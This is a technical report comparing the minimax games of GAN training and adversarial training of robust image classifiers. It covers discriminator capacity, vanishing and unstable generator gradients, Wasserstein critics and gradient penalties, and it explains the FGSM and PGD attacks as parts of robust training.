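# Discriminator capacity and equilibrium in adversarial training of robust classifiers

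## The two minimax games and what capacity means in each

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. Adversarial training is a different technique with a similar structure, used to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) harder to fool. An attacker alters each training input slightly to make the classifier err, and the classifier then trains on the altered inputs.

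GAN training and adversarial training of robust classifiers are both minimax games. In each, an algorithm adjusts one set of numbers to make some quantity small and another set to make the same quantity large. These two sets are called the players, and what the first learns depends heavily on how good its opponent is. Theorists have worked out much of this dependence for GAN discriminators, but the two games differ in several ways that need setting out before applying those results to robust classifiers.

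### A classifier, its loss and its gradients

A neural-network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and its output is a probability for each possible label. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how poorly that output matches the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

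A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives how fast the loss changes as each parameter moves, and ordinary training takes small steps against it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel moves while the parameters stay fixed, and an attacker takes steps along it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such examples work mainly because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. Increasing each pixel by $\epsilon$ if its weight is positive, and decreasing it by $\epsilon$ if its weight is negative, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This total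 grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a 28-by-28 image, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 and an invented average weight size of 0.1, the score rises by 19.6.

They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A linear classifier that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after every pixel moved by 0.25. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but MNIST images are close to pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Much smaller changes can fool a classifier on photographs. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, on their example picture.

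### The two objectives

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the GAN game as

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random draws, $x$ is a real sample from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and $z$ is a list of random numbers from a fixed noise distribution $p_z$. The generator $G$ turns $z$ into an artificial sample $G(z)$, and $p_g$ is the distribution of such samples. The discriminator $D$ outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a sample is real.

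The first term of $V$ is high when $D$ assigns high probabilities to real samples, and the second is high when $D$ assigns low probabilities to generated ones. The generator can affect only the second term. A discriminator that classifies every sample correctly with complete certainty brings $V$ to its maximum of 0. One that assigns probability ½ to every sample gives $V = \log \tfrac12 + \log \tfrac12 = -\log 4$, about −1.39. Apart from sign and scale, $V$ is the cross-entropy loss of a binary classifier, as Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*.

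Two variants of this objective are common. In the non-saturating version, the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. This gives it a stronger gradient early in training, but the game is no longer zero-sum, since one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. The Wasserstein GAN drops the logarithms and has the discriminator (called a "critic" here) maximise $\mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]$, with a limit on how steeply $D$ may vary.

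For classifiers the standard objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The pairs $(x, y)$ are now inputs with their correct labels, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attacker adds. The set $S$ contains the perturbations the attacker may use. In most work, it contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$). Finding the worst $\delta$ is the inner maximisation, and choosing $\theta$ is the outer minimisation. Because $S$ always includes $\delta = 0$, $\rho(\theta)$ is never below the classifier's ordinary loss. A classifier with $\rho(\theta)$ close to zero would withstand nearly every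 perturbation in $S$, including those produced by attacks not yet invented.

Training on random perturbations is a poor substitute for training against an attacker that maximises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise of the same size added, and these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same one-step attack that had supplied the training examples. Their objective was also milder than the one above, since it gave equal weight to the losses on the clean and altered inputs.

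In the GAN objective, the max is outside the averages, so the same discriminator is used for every sample. In adversarial training, the max is inside the average, so the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for each input. The survey by Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020), *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, uses one parameter vector for the discriminator but a list $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ for an attacker facing $N$ training examples. The attacker's problem therefore splits into $N$ separate searches, each over as many numbers as the input contains. The discriminator's problem does not split this way, because changing its parameters to catch one bad sample also changes its output on others.

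### FGSM and PGD

For a neural network nobody can expect to solve the inner maximisation exactly, because the loss is not a concave function of $\delta$ and may have many separate peaks. Attacks are approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper on adversarial examples, takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down. If the loss were linear across the whole perturbation set, no allowed perturbation could increase it more. FGSM also finds the worst case for logistic regression, the linear classifier in the test on threes and sevens. For deep networks it is only an approximation, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*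 (2016) that it was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best possible attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with several smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $t$ counts the steps. After each step, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result to the nearest allowed point. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at each current point $x^t$, so it can follow a curved loss surface (the formula printed by Mądry and colleagues omits the superscript inside the gradient). Their attack starts from a random point in the allowed region, and rerunning it from other random points gives more chances to find a higher loss. On MNIST they trained with $\epsilon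 = 0.3$ and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 pixel scale and 7 steps of size 2.

### Terms from game theory

Let $f(u, v)$ be the quantity that one player minimises by choosing $u$ and the other maximises by choosing $v$. A player's best response is the best choice against a fixed choice by the other player. If the discriminator $D$ can be any function, its best response to a given generator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. An attacker's best response is the worst perturbation in $S$ for each input, and Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the classifier can improve by training on that perturbation.

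Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define the two main notions of a solution side by side. A pair $(u^*, v^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$f(u^*, v) \le f(u^*, v^*) \le f(u, v^*) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v,$$

so that each choice is a best response to the other and neither player gains by moving alone. A Stackelberg solution belongs to a game with an order of play. The minimiser goes first, expecting the best reply, and therefore picks $u^*$ to minimise $\phi(u) = \max_v f(u, v)$. The maximiser then answers with a best response to $u^*$. If $f$ is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets, a Stackelberg solution always exists. A Nash equilibrium may not.

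Their example is $f(u, v) = \sin(u + v)$, where the minimiser chooses $u$ and the maximiser chooses $v$, both between 0 and $2\pi$. For any $u$, the maximiser can find a $v$ that makes the sine 1, and for any $v$, the minimiser can find a $u$ that makes it −1. At a Nash equilibrium the sine would have to equal both 1 and −1, so there is no equilibrium. The outcome is 1 if the minimiser goes first and −1 if the maximiser does.

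A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over single choices, which game theorists call pure strategies. If the minimiser draws $u$ uniformly from the whole range, the average of $\sin(u + v)$ is 0 for every $v$. The average is also 0 for every $u$ if the maximiser draws $v$ uniformly. Uniform mixing by both players is therefore an equilibrium, although the game has no pure equilibrium. A game has a value when $\min_u \max_v f$ equals $\max_v \min_u f$, and this value is the payoff each player can secure regardless of who goes first. The sine game has no value in pure strategies, but its value in mixed strategies is 0. In the original GAN game, where $G$ and $D$ can be any functions, the value is the $-\log 4$ computed above, reached when the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

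Jin and colleagues classify both GANs and adversarial training, in their standard formulations, as sequential games in which the generator or the classifier moves first. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, also treat the generator as the first mover, and *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) treats the sequential notion as the one most machine-learning applications need. The sequential notion suits classifiers because a real attacker can study the finished classifier before choosing a perturbation.

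Actual training follows this order only loosely. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues alternated $k$ discriminator updates with one generator update, and used $k = 1$ in their experiments because it took the least computation. The 2016 tutorial goes further and recommends updating both players simultaneously, one step each. Adversarial training with PGD runs a whole attack before every classifier update, which looks much closer to a true best response. But comparing PGD's 40 steps with the discriminator's one is not quite fair, because PGD starts again from a random point every time, while the discriminator keeps its parameters between rounds and can stay near its optimum if the generator changes slowly.

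### Who corresponds to whom

| | GAN training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises | Generator | Classifier |
| Maximises (the adversary) | Discriminator | Attacker |
| Usually kept after training | Generator | Classifier |
| Form of the adversary | One function shared by all samples | A separate perturbation for each input |
| Assigns labels | Discriminator | Classifier |

The discriminator in the first game has two possible counterparts in the second. It corresponds to the attacker in role, because both maximise their game's objective. It also resembles the classifier in function, because both label inputs and learn with a cross-entropy loss. The functional reading has some merit, because the generator learns from a gradient that passes back through the discriminator's input, much as an attacker uses $\nabla_x L$. On this reading, the generator corresponds to the attacker,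 since both try to fool a classifier.

People confused GANs with adversarial examples from the start. The original GAN paper already distinguishes the two on the grounds that adversarial examples are not a mechanism for training a generative model. It also acknowledges a connection, because if small changes can fool a classifier, a generator might fool its discriminator without producing anything a person would recognise.

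The meaning of a theorem about discriminators depends on whether we match the players of the two games by role or by function. One example is the claim that a very strong discriminator leaves its opponent without a useful gradient. Read by role, this implies that a strong attacker may stall the classifier's training. Read by function, it means that a classifier's gradients no longer help an attacker, which is a different problem with different remedies. The rest of this report matches players by role, so the discriminator corresponds to the attacker. It uses "adversary" for whichever player maximises and labels the functional reading wherever it appears.

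### What capacity means for each player

Papers on GANs often use "capacity" for the number of parameters in the discriminator. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way and contrasts it with the "enough capacity" assumed in older proofs, which in effect lets $D$ be any function. A smoothness constraint also limits the discriminator. The critic of a Wasserstein GAN must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs on two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs, so even a huge network cannot separate two nearby samples sharply. (Arora and colleagues also assume that the output is Lipschitz in the *parameters*, which is a separate condition.) The number of discriminator updates per generator update doesn't change what the discriminator can represent, only how near it comes to its best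 response.

An attacker that runs FGSM or PGD has no parameters. Its capacity depends on the perturbation set, usually given by $\epsilon$, and on how thoroughly it searches that set, which is determined by the number of steps and random restarts. Results that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 show the effect of search effort alone. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.3, the robust accuracy of a single MNIST classifier (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 56.1% against FGSM to 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

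Within each series, the classifier and the set of permitted perturbations stayed the same, and only the search improved. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbation in $S$, and a better search could lower it again. Raising $\epsilon$ changes the game by allowing perturbations that were previously forbidden. "A stronger attacker" can mean one with a better search or one with a larger $\epsilon$, and the two may affect training differently. Some attackers are neural networks that output a perturbation for any input, and their size is a further kind of capacity.

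For the generator and the classifier, capacity means the number of parameters. Mądry and colleagues varied the classifier's capacity on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. The smallest versions learned to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label.

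## Why a near-perfect discriminator can leave the generator without a gradient

The generator has no direct access to real data. It receives only the slope of the discriminator's output, which is how much that output would change if a generated sample moved slightly. A discriminator can separate real from generated samples perfectly and still have a slope of zero at every sample, which leaves the generator with no direction in which to improve.

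### What the generator minimises against an optimal discriminator

Keep the generator fixed and look at one point $x$. The choice of $D(x)$ affects the GAN objective only through

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log(1 - D(x)).$$

The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is zero when $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 - D(x))$. Solving for $D(x)$ gives the best response stated earlier, $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. Where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.75.

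The original GAN paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), puts $D^*$ back into the objective and finds that

$$V(D^*, G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g).$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its definition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log(p(x)/q(x))]$, which becomes infinite if $p$ produces samples where $q$ never does. JSD avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$:

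$$\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m).$$

The $-\log 4$ appears because the denominator of $D^*$ is $2m$, which puts a $\log \tfrac12$ into each half of the objective. JSD is 0 when the two distributions are equal and $\log 2$, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. In the second case, $V$ reaches its maximum of 0.

This suggests training the discriminator to its optimum, updating the generator with a small step that reduces the JSD, and repeating. In practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) set out to explain why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

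### Why perfect discriminators exist, and why they are flat

In one experiment, a DCGAN, a standard GAN for images, was trained for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. The generator was then frozen and a new discriminator trained from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples already looked good. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real and generated distributions was therefore at or near its maximum, although the real and generated images looked alike.

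The explanation depends on dimension. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 colour image, which is a list of 12,288 numbers. Its possible outputs form a sheet, or manifold, of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space, so they have no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for the usual kinds of network (strictly, the outputs lie in a countable union of such manifolds). They also cite evidence, but not a proof, that real images concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold.

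*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* covers the simplest case in Theorem 2.1, where the real and generated samples occupy two closed, bounded regions that do not touch. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the regions. Some smooth function $D^*$ equals 1 within $\delta/3$ of the real region, equals 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated one, and changes only in between. It is a perfect discriminator, and its gradient is zero at every sample because it is constant around each one. More generally, any differentiable discriminator has zero gradient at a generated sample where $D = 0$, because its output cannot fall below 0 and the sample is therefore at a minimum of $D$.

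Theorem 2.2 lets the two manifolds cross if they do not "perfectly align". They align if they meet at some point where their tangent directions together fail to span the whole space. Two curves in a plane align if they touch or run along each other, but not if they only cross at an angle. Without alignment, the crossing has fewer dimensions than either manifold, so a distribution spread continuously over its manifold gives the crossing zero probability. Every other point has a small neighbourhood free of the other manifold, and $D^*$ can be constant there. The theorem does not cover the outcome that GAN training aims for, in which the two manifolds coincide. But an arbitrarily small random shift of each manifold removes any alignment with probability 1, so the theorem still applies to a generator that is almost right.

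Under the same conditions, Theorem 2.3 puts the JSD at exactly $\log 2$ and both KL divergences at infinity, however close the manifolds are.

No real discriminator reaches $D^*$ exactly, so Theorem 2.4 deals with one that comes close. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient for a single noise vector $z$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \log(1 - D(g_\theta(z))) = -\frac{J_\theta g_\theta(z)^\top \, \nabla_x D(g_\theta(z))}{1 - D(g_\theta(z))},$$

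where $\theta$ now stands for the generator's parameters and the matrix $J_\theta g_\theta(z)$ gives the movement of the sample as they change. If $D$ is within $\epsilon$ of $D^*$, then its output and its slope at a generated sample are both at most $\epsilon$, because $D^*$ and its slope are zero there. The numerator is therefore at most $\epsilon$ times the size of the matrix, and the denominator is at least $1 - \epsilon$. If the mean squared size of the matrix is at most $M^2$, averaging over $z$ gives

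$$\big\| \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(g_\theta(z)))] \big\| < M \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the gradient is below $0.0101M$, and it shrinks to nothing as $\epsilon$ does. (This $\epsilon$ is a distance between discriminators and has no connection with the size of an attacker's perturbation.)

The distance in this theorem covers slopes as well as outputs. A discriminator that outputs 0.001 on every generated sample could still have steep slopes around those samples, and the bound would not apply to it. Arjovsky and Bottou tested whether trained discriminators also come close to the perfect discriminator in slope by training a new discriminator against each of their frozen DCGAN generators. As the discriminator trained, the norm of the generator's gradient fell quickly, in the most extreme case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps. Anyone training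 a GAN with this loss has to choose between an inaccurate gradient from a weak discriminator and hardly any gradient from a strong one.

### The non-saturating loss

Most GAN implementations replace this generator loss with the non-saturating loss, $-\log D(G(z))$. Let $D = \sigma(f)$, where $\sigma(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$ and $f$ is the log-odds that a sample is real. Apart from sign, the gradient that reaches a generated sample is $D \,\nabla f$ under the minimax loss and $(1 - D)\,\nabla f$ under the non-saturating loss. When the discriminator confidently rejects a sample, $D$ is close to 0, so the minimax loss scales $\nabla f$ by almost 0, while the non-saturating loss leaves it almost unchanged. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026), which applies GAN-style training to networks that solve physical equations, derives the same factor $D$ for the minimax loss and links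 it to saturation.

Suppose real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and generated samples follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. The optimal discriminator's log-odds are $50 - 10x$, with a slope of −10 everywhere. At $x = 10$, the centre of the generated samples, $D$ is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The slope of the minimax loss there is about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ in magnitude, while that of the non-saturating loss is almost 10 and moves samples toward the data. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, use a pair of separated Gaussians to argue that the vanishing-gradient criticism applies only to the minimax GAN.

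This fix requires the log-odds to have a usable slope. Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so their optimal log-odds are finite. When the supports are disjoint, the log-odds have no finite optimum and can keep growing in magnitude as long as the discriminator trains.

Arjovsky and Bottou found that the non-saturating loss replaced vanishing gradients with unstable ones. In the same frozen-generator test, gradient norms grew rapidly and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the DCGAN had already converged, and updates with these gradients made the samples visibly worse. Their Theorem 2.6 gives a possible mechanism. The gradient of $-\log D$ divides the slope of $D$ by $D$ itself, and near a perfect discriminator both are small errors around zero. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. Arjovsky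 and Bottou acknowledge that independence is too strong an assumption. Gaussian errors around zero would also make $D$ negative half the time, which is impossible for a probability, so the measured growth is better evidence of instability than the theorem.

They also showed that the non-saturating update follows the gradient of $\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\text{JSD}$ when the two distributions have densities and the discriminator is optimal. The JSD term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises implausible samples but hardly penalises leaving out whole categories of real data, which fits the common complaint that GANs produce convincing images with too little variety.

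### Two parallel segments

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) reduces the problem to one parameter. Real samples are points $(0, z)$ in the plane, with $z$ uniform between 0 and 1, so they fill a vertical segment. The generator outputs points $(\theta, z)$, which fill a parallel segment at distance $|\theta|$, and it only has to learn $\theta = 0$.

For any $\theta$ other than 0, the segments share no points. On the real segment, the average distribution $m$ is half as dense as the real one, so $\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) = \log 2$. The same holds for the generated segment, so the JSD, which averages the two divergences, is also $\log 2$. (The definition printed in *Wasserstein GAN* omits the factors of ½ and would give twice this, but the paper states the value as $\log 2$.) The JSD is the same whether the segments are 5 or 0.001 apart, and drops to 0 only at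 $\theta = 0$. Its gradient is therefore zero at every other $\theta$, so gradient descent on the JSD cannot move the generated segment toward the real one.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, does depend on $\theta$. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is mass times the distance moved:

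$$W(p, q) = \inf_{\gamma} \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \gamma}\big[\|x - y\|\big].$$

Each $\gamma$ is a transport plan, or coupling, that pairs points of $p$ with points of $q$. For the two segments, the plan that moves points the least shifts each one sideways by $|\theta|$, so $W = |\theta|$. The slope of $W$ is 1 or −1 whenever $\theta \neq 0$, so gradient descent always moves the generated segment towards the real one.

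Fedus and colleagues tested a version of this example. Their data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, their generator could produce only lines, and the discriminator had one hidden layer. With five discriminator updates per generator update, a non-saturating GAN that started on a parallel line moved onto the data line. GAN training can therefore succeed where gradient descent on the JSD would not move the generator. Discriminator strength still mattered, since 100 updates per generator update gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10. The fit also weakened in higher dimensions.

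### From added noise to a Lipschitz critic

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated samples. The blurred distributions overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them varies smoothly and its gradient pulls generated samples towards nearby real ones. However, a generator trained this way learns the blurred data. As *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) points out, the best amount of noise depends on the distance between the real and generated data manifolds and on the discriminator's capacity.

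The Wasserstein GAN needs no noise. Nobody can search over all transport plans directly, but a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality turns the search into one over functions:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)].$$

The function $f$ is the critic, and the 1-Lipschitz condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$ limits its steepness. For segments with $\theta > 0$, an optimal critic is the negative of the horizontal coordinate. It averages 0 on real samples and $-\theta$ on generated ones, a gap of $\theta$. The constraint prevents the critic from being steeper, and because its output is unbounded, it doesn't level off at the samples.

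Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $W$ is continuous in the generator's parameters and differentiable almost everywhere, under mild conditions that ordinary feedforward generators meet. They also prove that its gradient equals $-\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_\theta f(g_\theta(z))]$ for an optimal critic $f$, whenever both sides exist. Training the critic more therefore brings the generator's update closer to the gradient of $W$, and they recommend training it to optimality. In the minimax GAN, more discriminator training also brings the update closer to the true gradient, but that gradient is zero. They illustrated this with two separated Gaussians, on which a fully trained discriminator became flat while a fully trained critic kept a nearly constant slope. Their image experiments, however, used only five critic updates per generator update. In practice the critic is also a network of limited size,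 so it measures a neural net distance (the largest gap that any discriminator in its class can detect) and may underestimate $W$.

### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

The duality theorem requires a Lipschitz critic but gives no way to train one. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. This bounds the critic's slope by some unknown constant $K$ instead of 1, which only rescales the distance. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, but used it because it was simple and worked well enough.

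Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that critics with clipped weights learned functions far simpler than the optimal one on small artificial datasets. Most of the critics' weights ended up at the two ends of the permitted range. With each of three clipping thresholds (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), the gradient in a 12-layer critic grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the layers, so clipping can itself bring back a vanishing gradient.

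Their alternative leaves the weights alone and adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big].$$

They set $\lambda = 10$ and drew each $\hat{x}$ from the straight line between a real and a generated sample. The target is 1 because a differentiable optimal critic has gradient norm 1 along the line from $x$ to $y$ whenever the optimal transport plan pairs $x$ with $y$. On CIFAR-10, the penalty gave faster training and better images than clipping, even with the same optimiser and learning rate. Gradient penalties are also used against a separate problem, the cycling that *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves for simple GANs.

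Later that year, Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, objected to both steps of this reasoning. The property holds for pairs matched by the optimal plan, but the penalty pairs real and generated samples at random. An optimal critic may also be non-differentiable at sample points. For example, if the real data lie at 0 and the generated samples are split equally between −1 and 1, then $1 - |x|$ is an optimal critic with a kink at the real data. In general, an optimal critic has a kink wherever the optimal plan connects one point to two others in different directions.

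The kink can also fall on a generated sample. Suppose a single generated point is at $\theta$, between two equally likely real points at −1 and 1. Its average distance to the real points is 1 wherever it lies between them, so the gradient of $W$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. But the optimal critic is $|x - \theta|$, which has a slope of −1 to the left of the generated point and 1 to the right. A neural network smooths this kink and could give the generator any slope between −1 and 1.

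Petzka and colleagues accept that networks can closely approximate a kinked function, but argue that a penalty should not force the gradient norm to be 1 near a kink. They propose penalising only norms above 1, because the Lipschitz condition requires only that the norm not exceed 1, and report experiments that support this. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided penalty, which also penalises norms below 1, slightly better in early trials, though they did not investigate this fully.

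### Is the discriminator too large or too steep?

Even a small discriminator can cause this failure. An example on the parallel segments with $\theta = 1$ is $D(x) = \sigma(a(\tfrac12 - x_1))$, where $x_1$ is the horizontal coordinate. This is logistic regression with one weight and one offset. Its loss keeps falling as $a$ grows, so training to convergence would raise $a$ without limit.

| Steepness $a$ | $D$ at a generated sample | Slope passed on, minimax loss | Slope passed on, non-saturating loss |
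|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 9.9 |
| 40 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 40 |

One slope vanishes and the other grows, much as in the DCGAN measurements, even though the discriminator has only two parameters. A linear critic with its slope capped at 1 gives the generator a slope of 1 no matter how long the critic trains.

The perfect discriminator of Theorem 2.1 is infinitely differentiable, so a lack of smoothness isn't the cause either. But its steepness has no fixed limit, because it must rise from 0 to 1 across a third of the gap. When the gap is 0.01, that takes a slope of at least 300. Steepness is a separate property from size, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a construction for discriminator networks that controls approximation error and the Lipschitz constant together.

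*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) analyses discriminators of infinite width. Training uses finitely many samples, and the loss depends only on the discriminator's values at those samples. If the discriminator can be any function, as older theory assumed, its values everywhere else are arbitrary, so its slope at the samples is undefined. In a real network, those other values depend on the architecture. For an infinitely wide network, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes this dependence exactly. The kernel $k(x, y)$ gives how much a training step at the sample $y$ changes the output at $x$, and training adds up these changes.

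From this they prove that the trained discriminator has a well-defined gradient. It is smooth everywhere if the network's activation functions are smooth, and almost everywhere for ReLU networks (whose activation function has a corner at zero) with bias terms. They also point out that a constant loss need not mean a zero update, because the generator's update treats the discriminator as fixed. In the least-squares GAN, for example, the discriminator aims for an output of 1 on real samples and −1 on generated ones. At its optimum the generator's loss is the same wherever the samples lie. But −1 is not the lowest output available, so the discriminator can still slope at a generated sample. (When a classifier gets a usable gradient from an optimal attacker is a different question, for a later section.)

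Franceschi and colleagues conclude that useful gradients don't require a Lipschitz constraint. They train an infinitely wide discriminator from zero with the Wasserstein GAN's loss and no constraint. Its shape stays the same throughout training and only its height grows, so stopping early limits its slope. In a test with eight clusters of points, this discriminator moved the generated samples exactly onto the target, while finite networks did considerably worse. The test conditions were favourable, because the discriminator was reset to zero before every step and the samples were moved directly, without a generator network. Still, the infinitely wide discriminator gave the best gradients, which counts against the idea that size causes the failure.

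Newer experiments on images also point to the discriminator's steepness as the cause. In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN whose discriminator outputs a score between 0 and 1 and maximises the difference between its average scores on real and generated samples. Without a constraint, the optimal discriminator jumps from 0 to 1. They trained for 20 passes through the data with and without a gradient penalty and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares image statistics and is lower for better samples. The penalty lowered FID from above 300 to 44.2 on CIFAR-10, from above 300 to 9.2 on CelebA faces, and from above 400 to 28.4 on photographs of bedrooms.

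These are large effects with the objective held fixed. But the experiment did not vary the size of the network, and an objective that rewards an abrupt jump may need the penalty more than most. In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues did vary size, training 200 random architectures, with discriminators of 4 to 20 layers, on small ImageNet pictures. With the gradient penalty and Wasserstein loss, 189 scored above 5 on image quality, against 42 with the standard GAN loss. That comparison changed the loss and the penalty together, but Fedus and colleagues found that gradient penalties also improve non-saturating GANs, so the Wasserstein loss can't account for the whole benefit.

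*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports an apparent counterexample, in which smoothing the discriminator raised FID on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The smoothing used sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the network's weights. This does not directly limit how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input, and the GAN already used spectral normalisation to limit that steepness.

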